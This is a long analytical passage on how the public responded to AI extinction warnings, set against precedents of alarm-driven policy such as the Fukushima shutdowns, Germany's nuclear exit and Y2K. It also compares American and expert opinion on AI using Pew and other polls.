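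SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) suggests that a typical reader saw the news, perhaps mentioned it to someone in the room, and within the hour asked a chatbot to draft an email. That is plausible, but the article has no figures on how people used chatbots that week. It cites an October 2025 survey in which 53% of American adults thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, so many readers of Coxon's post already believed something like it.

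The warnings did not produce the havoc that some advocates had feared, but this does not show that people responded well. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see the public's reaction in September as good sense, while anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate will see it as a national version of Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment, in which people carried on because those around them did.

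### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics such as Lazar and his co-authors would rather governments dealt with the harm AI already does. A common complaint is that people who worry about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, following plans published in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its current effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then rated how much various dangers worried them.

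The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Emma Hoes summarized the result as people putting current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but notes that any bias it reveals would have run against finding that warnings of extinction don't distract people from immediate harms.

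The experiments showed people only a few headlines, far less than the coverage of September 2026, and measured worry rather than action. They also can't show whether discussion of extinction displaces other subjects where time and money are limited, as in a newspaper or a legislature. It didn't in the one available case, where the only AI bill the House Speaker scheduled after Coxon's warning was about data centers.

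The stronger worry about extinction messages may be that people don't act on them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and can't see where they fit in. In tests with 1,063 people, they found more support for messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of the authors work for a foundation that campaigns on AI. The paper predates Coxon's post, but the small protests after the post fit its account.

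### A slow and disputed threat

A tornado is visible, ends within minutes, and is nobody's fault, so neighbors can agree on what happened and who needs help. Harm from AI may worsen over years, experts dispute whether AI is dangerous at all, and some people profit from it. The sociologist William Freudenburg argued that disasters with human culprits and uncertain harm often produce a "corrosive community", in which people quarrel about blame and stop trusting each other. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, fishing towns went through nearly two decades of lawsuits. The solidarity that Drury and colleagues found in the tunnels may not appear in a dispute like that, and its absence could do harm even if nobody panics.

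Quarantelli's conditions suggest that mass flight from AI is unlikely, since there is nowhere to go. They apply less to despair. A student who expects the world to end in ten years may leave college, and a worker may stop saving for old age. These choices aren't panic, because they do little harm to others, but if millions of people made them and the forecast was wrong, the loss would be large.

One episode in the research resembles the AI warnings more than a bombing does. In 1990 Iben Browning, a consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave even odds of a major earthquake on the New Madrid fault in Missouri within two days of December 3. A panel of seismologists rejected the forecast. Many schools closed anyway, and residents stored water and bought earthquake insurance, but there was no mass flight, and no earthquake came. Some of these preparations were worth making, because the fault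 is real. Because Browning had named a date, people could see by December 6 that he was wrong. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and even if nothing happens in that time, the outcome will be compatible with his odds.

To settle whether warnings about AI cause panic, researchers would have to compare what people did after a warning with what they normally do. Bank withdrawals, absences from work, college enrollments and calls to crisis lines all leave daily or monthly records. If warnings cause panic, some of these should change sharply within days, and in ways that hurt other people.

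Payment records could also show whether people acted at all. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card data on 174 million American consumers and found that about 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Only 20–45% of a provider's customers stay for a year. If they leave at a steady rate, a provider loses roughly 6–13% of them in an ordinary month, so cancellations in September would have to exceed that rate to be evidence of a reaction. The same records for the autumn could answer the question SmarterArticles raises.

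Even if the data showed no change in behavior in September, we would not know how people would react to an official warning. In September the government did not confirm the danger, many experts disputed it, and nobody told the public to do anything. A harder test would be an official announcement that a particular AI system had escaped control, with instructions to disconnect equipment or expect failures in payments and power. Disaster research gives good reason to expect that most people would follow clear instructions and help their neighbors, but much less reason to expect that they would leave their money in the bank.

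## Has policy made in alarm done more harm than the hazard?

A government can pass laws in alarm even when the public is calm. People who expect this to happen with AI often point to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* argues that the antinuclear movement of the 1970s effectively destroyed civilian nuclear power in the United States, and that AI risks following the same path. This overstates the movement's effect, since reactors still generate nearly a fifth of American electricity and rising construction costs did much to stop new ones. But economists have counted the deaths that followed when other countries closed their reactors.

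### Japan after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, that of a plant worker who developed lung cancer. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford projected that the radiation would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100.

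The evacuation seems to have killed many more. Over 150,000 people left their homes, and officials in Fukushima Prefecture have certified about 2,300 deaths from the hardships that followed the disaster, mostly among old people. The earthquake and tsunami caused some of that hardship, but Miyagi Prefecture, where the tsunami killed about six times as many people, certified fewer than 1,000 such deaths.

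Nobody knew in the first days of the Fukushima accident how much radiation would escape, so an evacuation was defensible. However, emergency plans covered only about 10 kilometers around the plant, and the government soon cleared 20. Staff had to move very sick patients without a plan, and dozens from one hospital died. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues studied five nursing homes and found that residents died at about 2.7 times the previous rate after they were moved. The rate varied widely between homes, and the distance traveled did not explain the difference, so the care residents received on the way probably mattered a great deal.

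By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped. Two ran again for about a year, and the rest stayed off until at least August 2015. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised their prices by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use when prices rose, and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They found at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 cities from 2011 to 2014.

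Neidell and colleagues conclude that stopping the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident did. If the accident's toll includes the 2,300 certified deaths, this is true only when their estimate for the 21 cities is extended to all of Japan. Those cities hold about 28% of the country's population, so a similar effect nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths.

The government also asked people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different savings targets and found that the campaigns raised mortality, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used their air conditioners less. eceee's *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies* gives the study's estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year, about 60% of them in summer.

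The two estimates overlap because both count people who died after using less energy, so they can't be added together. The tsunami had also damaged coal and gas plants, so the closures weren't the only cause of the shortage. Some of the deaths were avoidable even with every reactor off, because the government could have told older people to keep their air conditioners on.

### Germany's nuclear exit

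Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months of the Fukushima accident and the last three in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, put the social cost at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

To get this figure, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that they trained an algorithm on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and transmission limits. They then ran it with and without the closures and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

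An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), used data only up to 2017 and gave a higher cost of $12 billion a year. That version is also the source of the 1,100 additional deaths a year quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000 early deaths in all. Even 1,100 deaths a year would total only 16,500 over the fifteen years since 2011.

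Whether the closures were an overreaction depends on how this cost compares with the cost of the accidents they prevented. Suppose a major accident would cost €200 billion, close to the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. The closures would break even if the ten closed reactors together had a 1.5% (3 ÷ 200) to 4% (8 ÷ 200) chance of such an accident each year. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have a 0.1% chance each year, so the danger would have to be 15 to 40 times greater than the record suggests. If an accident in crowded Germany would cost €1 trillion, the danger would still have to be three to eight times greater.

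By this test the exit was an overreaction, but alarm explains only part of it. Around 2000, Gerhard Schröder's government negotiated a complete phase-out. Angela Merkel's government later extended the reactors' lives, then returned to a version of the older plan after Fukushima. Had the original plan survived, some of the reactors would have closed in the 2010s even without the accident.

The policy stayed popular, with 81% support in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people could easily picture a nuclear accident, while nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant. The four big companies that owned the reactors also had less reason to fight the policy than one might expect. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, they lost little because they owned coal plants too.

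### Driving instead of flying

The best-known estimate of deaths from fear concerns travelers' choices rather than government policy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, compared fatal road crashes in each of the next twelve months with the average for 1996–2000, after allowing for a slight rise earlier in 2001. He found 1,505 more crashes than expected, or about 1,595 deaths. That is six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

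Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, describe the dispute that followed. Su and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that driving in America normally rose by about 2.9% a year, almost exactly the rise Gigerenzer had reported for the last three months of 2001. They found a significant increase in road deaths only in the Northeast, where police also issued more citations for drinking and drugs. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

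Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Americans had driven 27.2 miles more per person per month than in the previous autumn, compared with a usual rise of 9.9 miles. Deaths had increased where driving had increased, and living near New York made no difference. That answers much of the criticism, though estimates for the first three months still range from no detectable effect to 1,018 deaths. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* discusses whether the argument commits an ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National totals can't show that the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown.

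When people avoid something out of fear, the harm seems to depend on what they do instead. Spaniards took fewer trains for two months after the Madrid bombings of 2004, but they didn't drive more, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more bicycle journeys. They counted 214 additional cyclist casualties over six months, most of them presumably injuries, and no increase in car casualties.

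The screening of all checked bags, which the US government introduced at the end of 2002, is a closer parallel to regulation. Garrick Blalock and colleagues estimated that the inconvenience cut air travel by about 6%, and that about 130 people died in the last quarter of that year because travelers drove instead.

### Golden Rice

Scientists engineered Golden Rice to contain beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in approving the rice.

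They use the pessimistic scenario from an earlier study of how much disease the rice could prevent, and assume that farmers could have started planting in 2002. They calculate that the Indian government would have had to see drawbacks worth at least $199 million a year to justify waiting, and they treat this sum as a measure of the opposition's power. But they assume that a product was ready and that the government chose to hold it back, so their calculation can't show that activists caused the delay.

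The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call the claim that Golden Rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly" (Washington University in St. Louis, *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, 2020). Stone said in 2016 that the rice had not succeeded in the test plots of Philippine breeding institutes, and that he and Glover had found little evidence that activists were to blame (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016). The first version contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta carotene per gram, compared with up to 35 in later versions, so rice planted in 2002 would have done much less good.

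Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) stood by their conclusion that misguided regulation of Golden Rice had led to the loss of millions of healthy life years. Later events partly support this. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, and in 2024 a court stopped it after a petition by Greenpeace and a farmers' group. By then the rice was ready to use, and opponents did keep it from farmers. The evidence is much weaker for the early 2000s, which account for most of the 1.4 million years.

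### Alarms that left useful rules

Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness in the late 1950s, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. The United States escaped most of the damage because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it, and strengthened the safety rules. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on such a bill since 1959, mainly because of high drug prices, and it was close to failing when the thalidomide story broke. But the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half in the years after the law passed, and he thought patients had lost more than they gained. Few people now want to abolish drug trials, but many argue that approval takes too long.

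In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty that committed them to research but not to cuts, and two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs. They later tightened this to a phase-out, as manufacturers developed substitutes and regular scientific reviews confirmed the danger. According to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, ozone over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Some of the substitutes were strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

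Aviation rules have developed in response to crashes. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration. Investigators study each serious accident, and regulators change rules on training, equipment or design. By one count, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings around 1970 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

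The same system can also underreact. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, FAA staff calculated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying, and a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States. Airlines used other planes in the meantime, and the 737 MAX returned to service after Boeing modified it.

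The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300–600 billion on repairs, and little went wrong on January 1. Some errors got through, including one that gave more than 150 pregnant women in northern England wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

Skeptics note that countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less on Y2K repairs and also had few problems. Defenders answer that those countries depended less on computers and could install software that others had already fixed. The repairs probably prevented real failures, and some organizations probably spent far more than they needed to. New Year's Day would have been quiet whether the spending was necessary or excessive.

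### What separates the cases

| Case | Could people measure the harm beforehand? | What replaced the thing restricted? | Could the decision be reversed? | Was there a draft before the crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's reactors | Only roughly | Fossil fuels and less heating and cooling | Yes, slowly | No |
| Germany's reactors | Only roughly | Coal and imports | No, after dismantling | Yes |
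| Flying after 2001 | No | Often driving | Yes | No |
| Golden Rice | Partly | Supplements and other foods | Yes | Partly |
| Drug testing | Yes, in trials | Older drugs | Yes | Yes |
| CFCs | Yes, increasingly | New chemicals | Yes | Partly |
| Aviation | Yes, from accidents | Other planes | Yes | Partly |
| Y2K | Yes, by changing a computer's clock | Corrected software | Not needed | Yes |

Whether a policy did more harm than the hazard depended most on what replaced the thing it restricted. Per unit of electricity, coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power, and driving is far more dangerous than flying. New refrigerants and other planes, by contrast, did the same job with less danger. The next most important factor was measurement, which let regulators tighten or relax a rule as they learned more. Nobody can measure a small yearly chance of a meltdown, so Germans who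 overestimated it had little evidence to correct them.

Reversibility is a weaker guide to how much harm a reaction will do. After the September 11 attacks, travelers who drove because they were afraid to fly could go back to flying whenever they liked, but many died on the road before they did. Germany's nuclear exit counts against the idea that drafting a policy early makes it good, because the government had negotiated the exit a decade before Fukushima.

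Eight cases can't prove much, especially since people usually choose such cases to make a point, as when opponents of regulation cite nuclear power and supporters cite the ozone layer. The eight also include no ignored warnings, such as those about asbestos. The measurements are uneven too, because economists can count the deaths that follow a reactor's closure but nobody can count the victims of an accident that the closure prevented.

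In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to assess false alarms more systematically. They reviewed 88 cases that critics had called regulatory false alarms and concluded that only four were. One was the swine flu scare of 1976, when the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. This result is only partly reassuring, because they asked whether each hazard was real, not whether the response did more harm than it prevented. Closing nuclear reactors, for example, can cause more deaths than it prevents, even though nuclear accidents are a real hazard.

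### Which cases AI resembles

Some dangers of AI can be measured, as a drug's side effects can. Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it breaks into computers or helps people make biological weapons. For these dangers, drug trials are a reasonable precedent, including the delays they cause. The risk of extinction is more like the risk of a reactor meltdown, but harder to estimate, because AI has no record comparable to reactors' thousands of years of combined operation. Aviation's method of learning from each crash works for accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but not for an accident that nobody survives to investigate.

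What people would use in place of restricted AI depends on the rule. Under Barnett's plan to halt the training of more powerful models, people could keep using existing ones, much as airlines flew other planes. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases, as Bostrom does, would say that no substitute comes close. A rule that binds only careful companies could also let careless ones abroad take the lead, replacing a safer option with a more dangerous one, as when people drive instead of flying.

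Governments could lift a pause of a year or two more easily than Germany could rebuild its reactors, since the chips and most of the researchers would still be there. A ban of several decades would be much harder to undo. Nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model after people have copied it, so a short pause is easier to reverse than a release. This favors short restrictions before release, if the danger is large enough to justify them.

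If an AI rule works, the hazard it prevented might also look like a false alarm, as Y2K did. Unlike Y2K, though, AI has no date after which everyone can stop worrying, so officials could keep a useless rule indefinitely.

### Writing the rules before an emergency

Legislators in a crisis tend to pass proposals that already exist. Kefauver's bill and the ozone framework show how this can help, because governments that had done the slow work earlier could act soon after the shock. The Fukushima evacuation shows the harm that can result from having no workable plan. Several people who worry about AI want governments to prepare in the same way. Barnett would start tracking chips now, and Grace would have companies decide in advance which test results would make them stop.

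The USA PATRIOT Act is a warning that measures drafted before a crisis can serve their drafters' own aims, and that an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a power will end. Congress passed the act within seven weeks of September 11. It included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years, many of which had little to do with why the attacks succeeded. Legislators set 16 sections to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

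Alarm may produce a law even without a draft, so preparing one could make sense even to people who think the danger from AI is small and worry that a ready-made law is easier to pass. Suppose that, without a draft, there is a 30% chance that an AI accident leads to a hasty law with a net harm of 100, for an average of 30. If a prepared law would have a net harm of 40, and having the draft raises the chance of a law to 50%, the average harm is only 20. Drafting would be a mistake only if it raised the chance above 75%. The figures are invented, but they show why someone like Riley, who fears bad laws more than AI, could also want better ones written early. People who think the danger is large have another reason to want a draft, because a prepared law might prevent a catastrophe.

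The older cases suggest that whoever drafts a restriction should estimate what people will use instead and how dangerous that is, which the German government apparently never did for coal. They should also decide who needs an exemption, as older people in Japan needed their air conditioning. For AI, that might mean letting hospitals keep using an older model while engineers disconnect a faulty one. The draft should also specify the evidence that would end the restriction, and require a new vote to continue it.

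AI changes much faster than refrigerators, so a draft law with fixed technical limits would need revision every few months. Leicht gives examples of demands that were out of date within two years, and laws can become outdated in the same way. Rules about who may order a shutdown, how to carry it out and how to appeal it would last longer, and officials could rehearse them before anyone was frightened.

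## How far technologists and the public differ on AI

AI experts would probably help draft any emergency law on AI, and on the whole they like the technology far more than the people who would live under that law. The best measurement of this gap comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization. Pew asked many of the same questions of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024.

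### Pew's paired survey

Pew counted people as experts if they lived in the United States, worked on or studied AI, and had spoken at or written a paper for one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. It found 8,377 people who seemed to qualify, and about 12% of them completed the survey.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
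| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
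| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

AI experts and the public agree about who should restrain AI, though they disagree about what it will do for them. In both groups, 55% are highly concerned about biased decisions by AI, and only about one in ten expects AI to be good for elections. Most experts also worry that the rules will be too lax, so a poor understanding of AI doesn't readily explain why the public wants stricter ones.

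Experts were more pessimistic than the public about some jobs. Among experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Experts were also more pessimistic about lawyers' jobs, while the public was more pessimistic about the jobs of teachers and doctors.

Few of these experts run AI companies. Two-thirds worked at a college or university, 40% were students, and only 21%, or roughly 200 people, worked for a private company. The company experts were somewhat more optimistic than the academics. Among them, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 55% of academics, and 39% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, compared with 60% of academics. The gap between the public and the people who build AI may therefore be wider than the table suggests. The survey has no separate results for AI safety researchers, some of whom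 are more frightened than the public.

Men made up 74% of the experts, and 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Weighting men and women equally would lower the share of experts who expected a positive effect from 56% to about 50%, which is still almost three times the public's 17%.

### American opinion in 2026

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited, more concerned, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally.

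Nearly all of the rise since 2021 happened between 2022 and 2023, when the concerned share rose from 38% to 52%. ChatGPT was becoming famous then, and most of the disputes over data centers and layoffs came later. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, and changes that small could easily be due to chance, since Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for the latest survey.

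The average has held steady, but two age groups have moved in opposite directions. The share of adults under 30 who are concerned rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%.

Worry about jobs has grown too. In 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. If experts' views hadn't changed, the gap between them and the public on this question would have widened from 25 points to 32. But Pew has not published a new survey of experts, and AI has improved so much since 2024 that many of them may have changed their minds.

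More people use AI than before, but more expect it to harm society than to benefit it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. It also found that 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to be good. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found similar views on AI's effect on the country in a survey that spring, with 42% expecting a negative effect over the next decade and 17% a positive one.

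Other surveys suggest that feelings about AI have become more negative in ways Pew's main question does not capture, since a person can go from worried to angry and still choose "more concerned than excited" both times. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

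### After the September warnings

Several organizations, including Politico, polled Americans in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 91% thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

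These numbers are high, but they don't show that the warnings changed many minds. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, close to the 63% that Pew found in February.

Excluding undecided people doesn't reveal a rise either. In Pew's survey, 16% weren't sure about the pace of AI, and 75% of those with an opinion thought it was too fast. Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, and 65% of them said "too fast". The comparison is rough because undecided people who have to choose may settle for "about right". Polling firms also get different results at similar times. An Economist/YouGov poll in May, before any of the warnings, found 71% saying that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast,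 poll finds* (2026).

### Slow it or stop it?

On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Ten weeks later, Teslo published a poll of about 2,000 Americans by Blue Rose Research in which 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

Both results can be right. The Quinnipiac poll gave people four options for what AI companies should do. 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. If everyone in the first group would press the button and nobody outside these two groups would, reaching 58% would take another 28 points from the second group, or about six in ten of its members. These people would prefer a slowdown but would rather stop AI than let it continue at its present speed, so they would look like opponents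 of AI only in a poll without a middle option.

An imaginary button also works immediately and needs no inspectors. Someone who would press it might still vote against a law that required monitoring in data centers or restricted American companies but not Chinese ones.

Blue Rose also asked about futures that AI companies describe as success. It found that 65% opposed a world without work, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo concludes that people are rejecting AI even when it goes right.

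That conclusion assumes that respondents pictured a good version of "a world without work." The phrase could mean leisure with a generous income, but someone who has been reading about layoffs may think of eviction. Only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist, fewer than would stop AI from advancing, even though stopping AI now would presumably prevent superintelligence. Many people seem to be strongly uneasy about AI without having a settled view on superintelligence.

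### How wording changes the answer

Even questions about catastrophe, which sound similar in headlines, ask for different judgments:

| Question | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Does AI have the potential to destroy humanity? | Politico, September 2026 | 63% yes |
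| How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | SmarterArticles' October 2025 survey | 53% at least somewhat likely |
| How likely is AI to cause major harm to humans within 20 years? | McClain and colleagues, August 2024 | 35% extremely or very likely |

This table does not show a trend, because the questions differ as well as the dates. People can also be concerned about a disaster without expecting one. An AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of specialists, could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. The 73% figure therefore does not by itself show that the public and experts disagree about the facts. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

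The reasons given in a question also affect the answers. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that only 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed breakthroughs, even if that led to mistakes. Mentioning mistakes probably put some people off, so the figure probably understates support for fast development. Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback of safety rules instead, asking whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 86% still said yes.

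But support for regulation looks weaker when the question gives an argument for each side. When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal. That is a clear majority, but smaller than the overwhelming one for independent standards in these polls.

The answer options can also affect the result. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 65% expected AI to decrease the number of jobs, 18% expected an increase and 17% expected no effect. A month later, Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs, 5% expected more and 14% were unsure. The CBS results include no unsure group, so some undecided people may have answered that AI would increase jobs. That can't explain the whole difference, because nearly all of the undecided would have had to give that answer, and Pew's share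 expecting fewer jobs would still be six points higher than CBS's. Pew also asked about the next 20 years, while CBS set no date, and some people may expect AI to create jobs before it destroys them.

### Opinion and salience

The opinions people give pollsters may have little effect on what they do. Polls are bad at measuring salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or act. In the AP-NORC survey, people rated protecting workers about as important as keeping AI under human control, and most also considered the environment and economic growth highly important. These ratings don't show what people would give up for any of these goals.

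For years, well over 80% of Americans have told pollsters that they favor background checks on all gun buyers, yet Congress has never required them, partly because opponents are more likely to choose candidates based on the issue. The 64% who think AI is moving too fast could have just as little effect on policy. But if one in twenty of them chose a candidate on that basis, they would make up about 3% of the electorate, enough to decide a close race.

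People who care a great deal about AI also need to see a difference between the candidates on it before it will affect their vote. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

Open-ended questions are a better test of AI's salience, because people have to think of AI without a prompt. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and a sustained rise in answers about AI would be stronger evidence than another large majority on a question that mentions it. The growth in anger that Rutgers recorded may also matter more than it seems, since political scientists have found that anger leads people to take part in politics more reliably than anxiety does.

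### Other countries

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). About half of Americans, Italians and Greeks were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. South Korea is technologically advanced, so seeing more of AI doesn't automatically make people hostile to it.

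Pew's survey did not include China. In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 83% of respondents there said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population as a whole. Some may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Both could inflate the Chinese figure, but probably not by enough to explain the 44-point gap.

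In Europe, as in America, survey answers about AI depend on the question. A 2025 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission found that more than 60% of people in the European Union had a positive view of robots and AI at work, while 84% thought that AI at work needed careful management. People tend to answer more favorably when asked about workplace tools than about AI spreading through daily life. Nearly all the evidence on whether technologists misjudge "the public" comes from the United States, so anyone who claims that they do should say which country's public they mean.

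### Do technologists predict the public badly?

Technologists can disagree with the public and still judge the public's views accurately, just as a vegetarian may know exactly how many people eat meat. Tao Lin, the Anthropic researcher who said that people should be angry with him, has very different expectations from the average American but may understand the average American's reaction quite well.

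In Pew's paired survey of experts and the public, McClain and colleagues asked the experts how often people in the United States interact with AI, and 79% said several times a day or almost constantly. Only 27% of adults said they interact with it that often.

The experts may still have been right, because much AI works in the background, for example in spam filters, maps and social media feeds, and people can use it all day without noticing. Pew also asked the experts to estimate what people do, not how they would answer the survey or how they felt about AI.

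Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, told Pew's Eileen Yam in September 2025 that he and almost everyone he talks to about AI were "completely out of touch" with public feeling. He shared the common fear that AI will weaken people's abilities and relationships, but he would not have ranked it as his top concern.

Wiblin also suggested that a skeptic in the industry might assume people are nervous about every new technology. Yam answered with a Pew poll from 1999, when about 40% of Americans used the internet. 62% said they liked having so much information available, and there was no comparable worry about what the internet would do to society. She cautioned that the two technologies are hard to compare, because people chose to go online but often can't tell when they are dealing with AI.

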